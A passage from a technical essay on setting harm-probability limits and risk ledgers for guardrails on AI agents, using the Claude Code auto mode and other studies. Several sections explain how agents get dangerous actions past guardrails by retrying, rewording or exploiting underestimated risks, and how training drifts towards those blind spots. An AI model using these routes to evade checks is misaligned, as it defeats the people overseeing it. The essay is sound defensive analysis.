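The limit depends as much on the budget as on the number of prompts. If the harm is repairable and the budget allows 100 expected harms a year, the limit rises to 1.1 × 10^-10 per prompt.

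### When nobody knows N in advance

A company has to fix C before it knows how many actions its agents will take, and the count can rise quickly. Aghajani and colleagues report that tool calls on Sanity's server grew from 7,400 a month in September 2025 to 521,000 in April 2026. With a monthly budget of 0.01, the limit for September would have been 1.4 × 10^-6. Keeping that limit until April would have permitted 0.7 expected harms a month, 70 times the budget. The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply* reports that Google's token count rose from 9.7 trillion a month to 3.2 quadrillion in two years, a factor of 330. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often over time, so N would not stay constant even with a fixed number of users.

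One remedy is to forecast N, add a margin and enforce the result as a cap. The server company expects 30,000 actions a month, so it might set the cap at 40,000 and C at 0.01 ÷ 40,000 = 2.5 × 10^-7. If the forecast is right, the company uses at most three quarters of its budget. If the agents reach 40,000 actions early, the guardrail has to reject every action until the next month, even useful and harmless ones, so the company needs a safe way to pause its agents.

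Without a cap on the number of actions, expected harms are at most C times the average number taken, even if the agent's earlier results affect how long it continues. So a forecast that is right on average is enough to keep expected harms within budget. If the true average is twice the forecast, expected harms can reach twice the budget.

It is also possible to do without a forecast, by giving each action a smaller share than the one before. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so a company can give action t the limit

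C_t = 6B/(π²t²)

and the limits will add up to B however long the agent runs. With B = 0.01, the first action gets a limit of 0.0061, or 61 per cent of the whole budget. After 135 actions the series has used 99.5 per cent of the budget, and from then on its limits are stricter than the constant 3.3 × 10^-7 that the company would use for a month of 30,000 actions. The server company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, so they would reach this point within hours. By action 30,000 the limit is 6.8 × 10^-12, almost 50,000 times stricter than the constant one.

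Other series shrink more slowly, but if an unlimited number of actions share a finite budget and the limits never increase, the limits must eventually fall faster than 1/t.

For unlimited operation, Banerjee and Raju prove a weaker result, which limits how far CENTRY's own risk ratings exceed the component budgets on average, but not the probability that they ever do. They assume that CENTRY's corrections reduce any excess by a fixed fraction at each step, on average, apart from a small remaining error. The long-run average excess, measured as a sum of squares, is then at most that error divided by the fraction. For instance, an error of 0.001 and a reduction of 10 per cent per step give a limit of 0.01. Banerjee and Raju describe the assumption as strong and want operators to show that it holds for each system.

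Most companies would probably find it easier to renew the budget each year, as regulators do when they set a limit per reactor-year. At the start of each year, the company divides a fresh budget of 0.01 by the number of actions it expects that year, so the threshold becomes stricter only in proportion to the year's traffic. However, a company that takes most of one year's actions in December and most of the next year's in January could use almost two budgets within a few weeks.

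Renewing the budget every year sets no fixed limit on the total risk over decades. If the chance of harm is 0.01 in every year, given that none has happened before, the chance of at least one harm is 0.26 over 30 years, 0.39 over 50 and 0.63 over a century, and it keeps approaching certainty after that. A steady yearly rate may be enough for data losses that a company can compensate. For an irreversible harm, the lifetime total matters more, and keeping it at 0.01 over 50 years requires a yearly budget of 0.0002.

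If the company doesn't know how many years the deployment will last, it can apply the shrinking series to years instead of actions. Year y gets a budget of 6B/(π²y²), which the company divides equally among that year's actions. With a lifetime budget of 0.01, the first year gets 0.0061 and the thirtieth gets 6.8 × 10^-6. At 365,000 actions a year, the limit in year 30 is 1.9 × 10^-11 per action. That is very strict, but 365,000 times looser than the limit the action-by-action series would reach by the end of that year.

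## Should every action get the same limit?

An equal split gives every action the same share of the risk budget, but most actions need far less. If the limit is 10^-11 and reading a file carries a harm probability of 10^-14, the read leaves 99.9 per cent of its share unused, yet the guardrail still rejects a useful repair whose harm probability is 10^-10. A company can accept more actions within the same budget if it pools the shares and subtracts each action's risk from the total.

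### A single cut-off for the pool

Suppose for now that all actions are equally useful, so the company wants to accept as many as the budget allows. It should start with the safest. If the guardrail accepted an action at 10^-9 and rejected one at 10^-12, swapping the two would lower the total risk without changing the number of accepted actions. The best rule is therefore still a single cut-off, C*, set so that the harm probabilities of the accepted actions add up to the budget:

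N × E[p; p ≤ C*] = B

Here p is the probability that a proposed action causes harm. E[p; p ≤ C*] is the average of p over all proposed actions, with values above C* counted as zero because rejected actions cause no harm. N is the number of proposed actions, because the company can't know how many the guardrail will accept until it has chosen C*. The expected number of harms then equals B, whether or not the actions are independent.

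How far C* lies above B/N depends on the mix of actions. Take a budget of 0.01 and a billion proposals, so that B/N is 10^-11, and suppose the harm probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale from 10^-12 to 1. As many proposals then fall between 10^-12 and 10^-11 as between 0.1 and 1. The probability density of p is 1/(27.6p), where 27.6 is the natural logarithm of 10^12. Multiplying the density by p leaves the constant 1/27.6, so

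E[p; p ≤ C*] = (C* − 10^-12) ÷ 27.6.

A billion times this equals 0.01 when C* is about 2.8 × 10^-10, or 28 times B/N. At this limit the guardrail accepts 204 million actions, whereas at B/N it would accept 83 million and use 3 per cent of the budget. Part of the gain comes from no longer reserving risk for proposals that the guardrail rejects. Splitting the budget equally among only the accepted actions would put the limit at 6.6 × 10^-11 and accept 152 million.

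The gain is much larger when a few actions carry nearly all the risk. Suppose that all but 1,000 of the billion actions have a harm probability of 10^-14 each. Together they use about 0.00001 of the budget, which leaves 0.00999 for the other 1,000. Each of those can then have a harm probability of about 10^-5, which is a million times B/N.

The drawback of pooling is that C* keeps expected harms within B only if the company has forecast the mix of actions correctly, whereas the equal split does so for any mix. If all billion actions had a risk of exactly C*, expected harms would be 0.28 in the first example and 10,000 in the second.

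Control engineers have dealt with the same waste when planning routes for vehicles. They limit the probability that a vehicle breaks any of its constraints, such as staying clear of a wall, during a trip. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) starts with an equal share of risk for each constraint at each moment and computes the best plan. It then moves some of the unused risk from constraints the vehicle easily meets to those limiting the plan, and plans again. In 237 simulated problems with an allowed failure probability of 0.05, the final plans had an average failure probability of 0.038. An older method with a very cautious bound stayed below 0.00001, but its plans needed almost four times as much control effort. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) directly compares the iterative method with an equal split. With an allowed risk of 0.03, the equal split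 left the true risk far below the limit, while the iterative method came close to it.

### When some actions are worth more than others

A racing driver who accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of crashing should take most of that risk at the corners, because driving close to the wall saves more time there than on the straight. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) uses this example to introduce a price of risk. Each vehicle in a group "buys" risk at a common price, which a central program raises when total demand exceeds the risk allowed for the group and lowers when demand falls below it.

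The same idea gives a rule for a guardrail. Let v be the value of an action and λ the price of one unit of risk, here one expected harm. An action is worth its risk if v is at least λ × p, so the guardrail accepts it when

p ≤ v/λ.

The company sets λ so that the accepted actions use up the risk budget, B. No other selection within the budget can have a higher total value. The company accepts exactly those actions for which v − λp is not negative, so no other selection has a higher total of v − λp. Any selection within the budget also uses at most B of risk, so its total value can't be higher. If every action has the same value, v/λ equals C* for all of them.

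Suppose the server company, with its monthly budget of 0.01, expects these proposals:

| Action | Number | Value of each | Harm probability of each | Risk of accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 29,000 | $1 | 10^-8 | 0.00029 |
| Clearing out old files | 900 | $5 | 10^-5 | 0.009 |
| Emergency repair | 100 | $2,000 | 5 × 10^-5 | 0.005 |

With a single cut-off, the guardrail would accept the maintenance and the clearing out of files but reject every repair, for a total value of $33,500. With λ at $500,000 per expected loss, the limit for a repair is 2,000 ÷ 500,000 = 0.004, so all the repairs pass. The limit for clearing out files is exactly 10^-5, and the guardrail accepts 471 of those actions before the budget runs out. This raises the total value to about $231,000 with the same budget.

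The price λ reflects how scarce the risk budget is, and it can be far below the cost of the harm. If losing customer data costs $10 million and clearing out old files has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that loss, each cleanup has an expected cost of $100. The company should reject a cleanup worth $5, even with budget to spare. It can do this by setting the price to λ or the cost of the harm, whichever is larger.

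Value-weighted limits depart from the original proposals, in which an action's usefulness does not affect whether the guardrail allows it. They also let an agent cheat, because overstating an action's value tenfold raises its limit tenfold. The values should therefore come from a fixed list drawn up by the company, never from the agent. A separate maximum for any single action would also be wise, since one repair at its limit of 0.004 would use 40 per cent of the month's budget.

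### Harms of different severity

If the possible harms share a unit, such as dollars, the company can multiply each harm's probability by its severity, add the results and set the budget in that unit. But such a budget, like a limit on expected deaths, treats many small harms the same as one disaster with the same expected harm.

Separate budgets for each harm event avoid this. Each event then has its own price, and the guardrail accepts an action if

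v ≥ λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + …

If we price a lost file at $200 and a lost archive at $500,000, an action with a 1% chance of losing a file and a one-in-a-million chance of losing an archive has to be worth at least $2.50, its expected loss. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) allows separate charges for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure where no common unit makes sense.

Another option is to give the worst outcomes extra weight. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, generate several possible results of an agent's next step, score how bad each would be and average only the worst scores, giving the most weight to the highest. The agent can take the step if this average fits within what remains of a budget for the whole task. In one set of attacks on an agent built on Llama3-70B, the success rate fell from 88 to 44 per cent. The scores come from rules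 and a language model, though, so keeping within the budget doesn't establish a limit on the probability of harm.

### The running ledger

A budget that shrinks as the agent acts also removes the main danger of a pooled cut-off, which is that it depends on a correct forecast. The balance starts the month at B. The guardrail accepts an action only if its harm probability exceeds neither the current limit nor the remaining balance, and then deducts that probability from the balance. Rejected actions leave the balance unchanged. For the server company, copying the database has a harm probability of 0.0002, so one copy would reduce the balance from 0.01 to 0.0098, and 50 copies would use it up.

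The deductions can't add up to more than B, whatever the agent proposes. If each deduction is the correct harm probability given everything that has happened so far, the expected number of harms equals the expected total of the deductions, so it can't exceed B either. The company doesn't need to know N or the mix of actions for this guarantee. It needs a forecast only to choose a limit that makes good use of the budget.

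The system must not refund an action's risk to the budget just because the action turned out well. Otherwise, an agent could repeat an action with a 0.01 chance of harm until the harm happened. Mohammadi's ledger does refund the risk of actions that the agent cancels or successfully reverses. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar ledger in insurance terms, with each action drawing on a reserve of capital. If the charge is too large for the remaining reserve, the system substitutes a safer action, such as recording a proposed deletion or drafting a large payment for a person to approve.

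Medical statisticians have budgeted risk this way for decades. Each time researchers check a trial's results, they could mistake luck for a real effect, so they fix the total probability of that error, known as alpha, often at 5 per cent. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares alpha to $5 in a bank account, of which researchers might spend $1 at each of three early checks and $2 at the end.

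The number of checks can change during a trial, just as the number of actions an agent takes can change. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) has researchers choose a spending function in advance, which sets how much of the total allowed chance of a false positive they may have used by any point in the trial. Each check gets the amount by which the function has risen since the previous check. One of the paper's functions releases 62 per cent of the total by the halfway point. Another releases less than an eighth by then if the total is 5 per cent. Researchers who save most of the total for the end are unlikely to stop a trial very early, which suits treatments whose long-term effects matter most.

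A company can pace its use of the risk budget in the same way, with more flexibility. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* points out that the timing of checks in a trial has to be independent of the results so far. But an agent may react to earlier results, because each new harm probability already accounts for them.

### Evidence from semantic caches

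Pooling and a ledger have been tried together on a more ordinary error, wrong answers from a semantic cache. The cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question resembles an old one. This saves a call to the model, but the old answer may be wrong for the new question, so the operator limits the share of queries that may get a wrong reused answer.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that vCache, an existing system that applies the limit to each query separately, used only 12 to 55 per cent of the errors it was allowed. They tested it on chat prompts, classification tasks and web searches. Their own system, Surplus, works in three steps:

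1. It sorts queries into 48 risk classes and reuses answers in the safest classes first, going as far up as the estimated total of errors allows.
2. It sends a fifth of the queries it could have answered to the model anyway, to check whether the stored answer was right. Each wrong answer it finds this way stands for four that it served to users.
3. A ledger compares the estimated errors so far with the errors allowed so far, and lowers the cut-off if they run ahead.

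Across five streams of queries, each tested with limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations and vCache in 14. On the three streams in random order, Surplus reused answers 40 per cent more often than vCache. Surplus did worse in one combination where both stayed within the limit, reusing answers for 36 per cent of queries while vCache reused them for 39 per cent.

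The experiment also shows that relying on a stale forecast can push errors over the limit. Another method set its cut-off on the first tenth of each stream and never updated it. When the queries arrived sorted by topic, its errors reached 18 times the limit. Surplus stayed within the limit without its ledger as long as fresh checks kept updating the risk estimates. With neither the ledger nor the fresh checks, it exceeded the limit by up to 23 per cent.

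This is good evidence that separate limits waste a budget, but errors are easier to measure for a cache than for most harm guardrails. A cache's operator can check whether a stored answer was wrong by querying the model, and an error rate near one in 100 soon yields plenty of examples. A company can't learn whether a deletion's harm probability is 10^-11 by carrying out a sample of deletions. Even for the cache, the limit is only as strict as the labels that define an error, and human reviewers applied a stricter standard to web searches than the benchmark's labels did.

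### How a ledger can fail, and what the remedies cost

A burst of risky actions can use up the ledger's budget early, which blocks even harmless actions until the next period. Mohammadi simulated this with 50 purchasing agents sharing a budget of $250,000 in possible losses. When a price alert prompted them all to try to buy at once, the ledger accepted 14 per cent of the attempted purchases, and purchases largely stopped afterwards. Doubling the budget let more through, but losses then exceeded the company's actual tolerance in up to a third of runs.

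Letting a separate authority approve up to 50 extra actions per period brought later activity back to 93 per cent of normal. It also added $75,000 of exposure, 30 per cent of the original budget. A company that plans to grant such exceptions should count them in B from the start.

Pacing prevents a burst from using the whole month's budget, but it delays actions that carry a lot of risk. If the server company releases its risk budget of 0.01 evenly over 30 days, a valuable action with a risk of 0.001 must wait three days for enough budget to build up, even if the agents do nothing else. Renewing the budget more often shortens the wait but raises the total risk allowed. In Mohammadi's simulation, a campaign of purchases spread over three periods got 72 per cent of its volume through because the budget reset each period.

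Reserving part of the budget for low-risk actions is more efficient. In the example with 1,000 risky actions, a reserve of only a thousandth of the budget covers the rest of the billion, so an agent could keep reading files after the main balance had run out. In the example with an even spread on a log scale, covering actions at or below 10^-11 takes about 3 per cent of the budget.

If agents make ten times as many proposals as the company forecast, with the same mix of risks, a fixed C* without a ledger would let expected harms rise to ten times B. A ledger would keep them at B, but the budget would run out about a tenth of the way through the period. The company can reduce this disruption by regularly recomputing C* from the remaining balance and the latest forecast. A forecast borrowed from another kind of work may be unreliable, since Chen found that the reserve needed to release half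 of the agents' requested authority varied 22-fold across four settings, including database changes and airline bookings.

Pooling can also give most of the budget to a few customers. If the 1,000 risky actions come from ten customers, those ten get 99.9 per cent of it. That may be acceptable if only they would suffer the harm, but it is hard to defend if everyone's data is at stake. The company could cap each customer at 1 per cent of the budget. If each of the ten took 100 risky actions, their limit would fall from 10^-5 to 10^-6 per action, and about 90 per cent of the budget would go unused.

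Caps protect other users. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker could move $459,000 by splitting up a large transfer, but a cap of 5 per cent per agent cut this to $200,000. Where one group of agents was hogging the budget, a sub-budget of 60 per cent raised the share of work that another group could complete from 48 to 89 per cent. An alternative is to charge users real money for risk. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2008) proposed a market of this sort for employees who want access to sensitive information. Among paying customers, however, such a market would favour the richest, who may not bear the harm.

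A ledger also requires more precise estimates than an equal split does. To apply a limit of 10^-11, the estimator only has to determine whether an action's probability of harm is above or below it. A ledger deducts the estimate itself, so a billion routine actions would use a thousandth of the 0.01 budget if each were estimated at 10^-14, but all of it at 10^-11. If the estimator never outputs a probability below 10^-6, a ledger can accept at most 10,000 actions, although an equal split among a billion would accept none.

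## How should the limit allow for errors in the harm estimate?

The calculations so far assume that the harm probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, the threshold C still determines which actions pass, but it no longer limits the harm they cause. A learned predictor will make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues leave open the problem of how a guardrail should correct for the dangerous ones. An estimate that is very uncertain but not mistaken needs no correction.

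### When the estimate needs no correction

Suppose the server company's agent proposes deleting two files. File A has a backup, and restoring from it fails one time in ten million. The estimator gives a one in ten million chance that file B has no backup, in which case deleting it would certainly lose data. Both deletions get an estimated probability of loss of 10^-7. The estimate for B is much less certain, because the true probability is either 0 or 1, but ten million deletions of either kind would cause one expected loss. B's estimate already includes the doubt about its backup, so adding a margin for that doubt would count it twice.

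This works if the estimates are calibrated among the accepted actions, meaning that one in ten million of the accepted actions with an estimate of 10^-7 causes harm, and likewise for every other value. The expected number of harms then equals the expected sum of the estimates, so a ledger that keeps this sum within the budget B also keeps the expected number of harms within B. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines a general version called decision calibration, in which the loss that someone computes from the predictions equals the true loss from acting on them. For a risk budget, it's enough if the estimates add up to at least the expected number of harms.

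An estimator can be right on average across all proposed actions, which is how developers usually measure calibration, and still underestimate the harm from the actions a guardrail accepts. Suppose every action has a true harm probability of 0.001, and the estimator assigns 0 to half of them and 0.002 to the other half. The average estimate is correct, but a guardrail with a limit of 0.0005 accepts only the actions estimated at 0, each of which has a true harm probability of 0.001.

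Current guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, are far too imprecise for the limits derived earlier. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and actual rates across bins of predictions. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.0875 for its own model and 0.1384 for a competitor, Qwen3Guard. The model in *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which was trained specifically to output calibrated probabilities, had an error of 0.0249 in one test, still about 75,000 times the server company's limit of 3.3 × 10^-7.

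Part of this comes from the training data. For each unfinished answer, Huang and colleagues generated 16 continuations and used the share that a judge model called unsafe as the training target, so the smallest target above zero is about 1/16. A model can estimate smaller risks by averaging over many similar examples, but it would need millions of samples to tell a one-in-a-million risk from zero.

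The stricter the limit, the greater the loss from a given error. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives a medical example that can be reversed to apply to guardrails. Suppose a harmless action is worth 1 unit, and the loss from a harm is just large enough that accepting an action breaks even when its harm probability equals the limit, C. If the estimator outputs 0 and the true probability is e, accepting the action yields 1 − e/C on average. With C at one in a million, an error of 0.001 turns an apparent gain of 1 into an average loss of 999.

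### A margin for error

If the estimate can be wrong by at most ε, the guardrail should accept an action only when

estimate + ε ≤ C.

The true probability is at most the estimate plus ε, so it can't exceed C. With an ε of 10^-7, the server company would accept estimates up to 2.3 × 10^-7.

An estimate can't be below zero, so nothing passes when ε is larger than C. The estimator's error therefore has to be smaller than the limit, which is 10^-11 for a billion actions and a budget of 0.01. A ledger also has to deduct ε for each action, on top of the estimate. At an ε of 10^-7, the company's 30,000 monthly actions would use 0.003 of its 0.01 budget, or 30 per cent, even if every estimate were zero.

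A proportional margin suits very small probabilities better. If the true probability is never more than ten times the estimate, the guardrail can multiply each estimate by ten before comparing it with C. Reading a file at 10^-14 would then still pass a limit of 10^-11. But someone has to justify the factor of ten for every action, including kinds of action that nobody has tested. (Another cautious approach takes the highest estimate from any plausible theory.)

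Margins of this kind cause some wrong rejections even where the errors are well understood. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) simulates a factory that approves production processes on limited data. A margin cut expected losses by more than 90 per cent when a wrong approval cost at least 20 times as much as a wrong rejection, but the factory also rejected somewhat more of the processes that were only just good enough.

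### When the error is as large as the slack

A large enough error can make it impossible to show that a system is safe, however much testing a company does. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AGENT-RISK* for a company that wants to add a gate to an agent it already runs. The gate refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. The company's logs from before the change don't record what the agent would have done after a refusal, so the company restores the agent's saved state at the point where the gate would have refused and runs it again from there.

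The result uses three quantities:

- m is the share of episodes (complete runs of the agent) whose outcome the log leaves open.
- γ is the largest possible difference between the harm probability in a rerun and in real use.
- ζ is the slack, meaning the highest acceptable harm rate minus the true rate with the new gate.

If m × γ is at least ζ, no test can reliably certify the gate. If m × γ is smaller, certification is possible, but the number of reruns it takes grows without limit as m × γ approaches ζ.

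The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the gate is safe and the reruns are accurate. In the second, the rate of harm in the open episodes is higher by slightly more than ζ/m, just enough to push the total over the acceptable rate, but the reruns understate it by γ. If γ is at least ζ/m, the reruns can miss all but an arbitrarily small part of that increase. The logs are then identical in both worlds, and the reruns are nearly the same. Any test therefore certifies the gate about equally often in each world, so a test that rarely certifies the unsafe gate also rarely certifies the safe one.

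When γ is smaller than ζ/m, the reruns do show more harm in the second world, and the company needs enough of them to notice. Suppose the log leaves 20 per cent of episodes open, 10 per cent of those end in harm, and the slack is 0.03. For a test that certifies a safe gate at least 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one at most 5 per cent, the formula gives these minimums:

| Largest rerun error γ | Average number of reruns needed, at least |
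|---|---|
| 0 | 37 |
| 0.10 | about 240 |
| 0.14 | about 5,000 |
| 0.149 | about 480,000 |
| 0.15 or more | no number is enough |

The theorem assumes that episodes are independent and that all open episodes have the same harm probability. In an experiment with an agent running commands in a sandbox, the reruns predicted harm rates of 0.279 and 0.158 for two gates, and the live rates were 0.288 and 0.165. The predictions were close, but they slightly underestimated the live rate in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

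A similar limit applies to a guardrail's budget. Suppose the estimates for the server company's 30,000 actions add up to 0.004, which leaves 0.006 of its budget of 0.01. If each estimate could be too low by as much as ε, the true total could be up to 30,000 × ε higher. Once ε exceeds 2 × 10^-7, the company can't be sure from the estimates alone that it is within its budget.

### One missed danger in a billion actions

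An estimator that is accurate for almost every action can still break the budget if it is badly wrong about a few. For example, with a billion proposed actions and a budget of 0.01, C is 10^-11. If one action in a million is dangerous, with a harm probability of 0.1, and the guardrail misses one dangerous action in 1,000, it will allow about one dangerous action. That action's harm probability is ten times the whole budget.

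1. There are 10^9 × 10^-6 = 1,000 dangerous actions.
2. The guardrail wrongly accepts 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 of them, on average.
3. That one adds 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 expected harms.

This is ten times the budget. All the other accepted actions together can add at most 0.01. Lowering C to 10^-12 would reduce that maximum to 0.001, but the company would still accept the dangerous action if the estimator had put its risk near zero. Even if the ordinary actions were perfectly safe, the company would need to miss fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000 to stay within the budget.

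Expected harm depends as much on the agent as on the guardrail. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a check multiplies the prior odds that a proposal is good by the rate at which it accepts good proposals divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In the example, the guardrail improves the odds 1,000-fold, from a million to one to a billion to one. If the agent proposed dangerous actions ten times as often, expected harm would rise tenfold.

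Such misses barely affect averages, because 0.1 expected harms spread over a billion actions raises the average harm probability by only 10^-10. Bengio and colleagues saw a milder version in their simulated game. When their guardrail relied on only the most plausible theories, it often overestimated the risk of safer actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5.

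A miss rate of one in 1,000 would also be very good by current standards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks a coding agent's actions. It blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous test commands, a miss rate of 11 per cent. People approving the commands by hand caught only 143. In separate tests designed to find the guardrail's weaknesses, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements. These were artificial cases, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. With an 11 per cent miss rate, the example would have 11 expected harms, 1,100 times the budget.

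Reducing misses usually means blocking more harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier two-stage version. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A second, more careful check of the blocked actions cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The sample had only 52 dangerous actions, so the miss rates are rough.

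### Why accepted actions tend to be riskier than they look

The guardrail accepts actions with low estimates, and some estimates are low because they are wrong. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and average zero, and an action's true risk is one standard deviation above the limit. The guardrail accepts this action 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the estimate is too low by 1.53 standard deviations on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives this calculation for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best.

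The bias grows when an agent compares many candidates and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by that amount.

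Suppose every candidate action has a true risk of 10^-8, and the standard deviation of the estimation error is a factor of ten. The lowest of four estimates is then typically about 9 × 10^-10, and the lowest of 16 about 1.7 × 10^-10. With a limit of 10^-9, about half the time an agent that considers four candidates will find at least one that passes, although the true risk of each is ten times the limit.

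This bias comes only from errors that differ between candidates. If the estimator underestimates all of them by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, but every estimate is still too low. (Errors shared across many running copies raise further problems.)

The effect can be large. When Hu and Tang had language models improve their own instructions using the same 16 test questions throughout, the final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

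An agent can exploit errors in the harm estimate without intending to. If its training rewards finished tasks, and the guardrail blocks some ways of finishing them, training will favour actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how optimisation moves decisions towards cases where the estimates are least reliable, which makes the errors larger. An estimator that was well calibrated at first may therefore be badly calibrated on the actions an agent proposes after a year of training against it.

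### What happens when the agent tries again

An agent whose action the guardrail has rejected may propose another version of it. Let s be the chance that the guardrail wrongly accepts a dangerous action on one try. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in k tries follows the same formula as the chance of harm over many actions:

1 − (1 − s)^k.

When k × s is small, this chance is roughly k × s, so ten tries are about ten times as dangerous as one. If the estimator makes exactly the same error every time, the chance stays at s, because further tries only repeat the first result.

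Real errors probably fall in between. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, models repeated checks by giving each candidate its own acceptance probability, q, drawn from a beta distribution. The chance of a false acceptance within k tries is then 1 minus the average of (1 − q)^k. With an average q of 0.001 and strongly related errors (a beta distribution with a concentration of 1), the three cases compare as follows:

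| Number of tries | Independent errors | Strongly related errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0029 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.0052 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.0075 | 0.001 |

If each of the 1,000 dangerous actions in the earlier example were tried ten times independently, about ten would get through, and expected harms would rise from 0.1 to 1.

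Zhao and colleagues measured how much harm can follow a refusal. If every refusal had ended the episode, their two gates would have had harm rates of 0.2445 and 0.1002. But the agents could continue after a refusal, and the live rates were 0.288 and 0.165. For the second gate, almost 40 per cent of the harm came from what agents did after a refusal. Their rule for approving a gate required a harm rate of at most 0.25, so counting refusals as stops would have led them to wrongly approve the first gate.

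### Correcting for selection

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what is typical for similar cases. Suppose deletions typically have a risk of 10^-6, and both their true risks and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An estimate of 10^-10 is four factors of ten below the typical risk. Two of those factors are probably error, so the adjusted median is 10^-8. The budget depends on the average risk, which is higher because a few deletions could be far riskier than the median. The average is about 3.8 × 10^-8, or 380 times the original estimate.

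If the assumptions about typical risks and errors are right, the adjusted estimates stay correct on average even when the agent picks the action with the lowest estimate. But an agent that searches for low estimates may change which risks and errors are typical. The adjustment then has to account for how the agent found the action as well as what the action is.

Another option is to reassess the chosen action using information that was not used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 new questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although individual results were still off by about 6 percentage points. A second harm model is a weaker safeguard than new evidence. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that accurate, calibrated models can overestimate the benefits of a chosen policy, even when researchers choose the policy on one dataset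 and evaluate it with a model trained on another.

### Fixed scores and limits on attempts

If the agent proposes the same action again in the same circumstances, the guardrail can reuse its first estimate, so the chance of a false acceptance stays at s however many times the agent asks. If the agent rewords a proposal without changing its effect, the guardrail can use the highest estimate so far. A new estimate is appropriate when something relevant has changed, such as when the server company's agent has copied the database and again proposes deleting the original. The difficulty is recognising that two proposals have the same effect.

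*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote of independent checks on the same proposal makes errors exponentially rarer, whereas drawing new proposals is a form of search. Independent errors therefore help a guardrail that checks each proposal several times, but hurt one that faces repeated proposals. Repeated checks may add little in practice, because different judges can make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

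The company can also deduct from the budget for attempted actions that the guardrail rejects. The ledger described earlier deducts nothing for these, which is correct only if the estimates are correct. With a miss rate of 0.001 and a harm probability of 0.1, each dangerous proposal carries an expected harm of 0.0001 before the guardrail decides. If the company deducts that amount for every rejection, a budget of 0.01 covers about 100 rejections. But false alarms would also use up the budget. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 0.4 per cent, 30,000 harmless actions would produce 120 rejections in a month. The company would have to deduct less for rejected actions that were probably harmless, which requires another estimate.

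A simpler rule is to cap the number of rejections. Anthropic's guardrail returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the earlier version shut the agent down if nobody was there to ask. If the guardrail misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands and its errors are independent, an agent that tries a dangerous command three times has a 30 per cent chance of getting it through, so a cap can't make up for a high miss rate. Manual approval may also be a weak fallback, because people caught few dangerous commands in the test, although someone who knows that the guardrail has just blocked three actions would presumably look more carefully.

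How strict the cap should be also depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) finds that in dangerous tasks with several steps, how fast the risk grows with the number of attempts depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases. The same number of attempts carries more risk if the agent keeps its progress after a rejection, because each step then has to succeed only once, whereas an agent that has to start again must get every step through in one run.

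## What does a worst-case Bayesian estimate add?

A margin for error works only if someone can say how wrong the harm estimate might be. Bengio and colleagues (2024) instead consider many theories of how the world works and use the highest harm probability that any plausible theory gives.

They explain the idea with a committee of wise people. The members' theories all fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but no one knows which. If the committee averages its members' harm estimates, the majority can outvote the member who is right, whereas the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

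Real theories don't all fit the data equally well, so someone has to decide which are plausible enough to count. File B in the earlier example had a one in ten million chance of having no backup, so the average over both possibilities was 10^-7. The worst case is 1 if the theory that there is no backup counts as plausible, and 0 if it doesn't, so it depends heavily on the plausibility cut-off, α.

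### From the data to a bound

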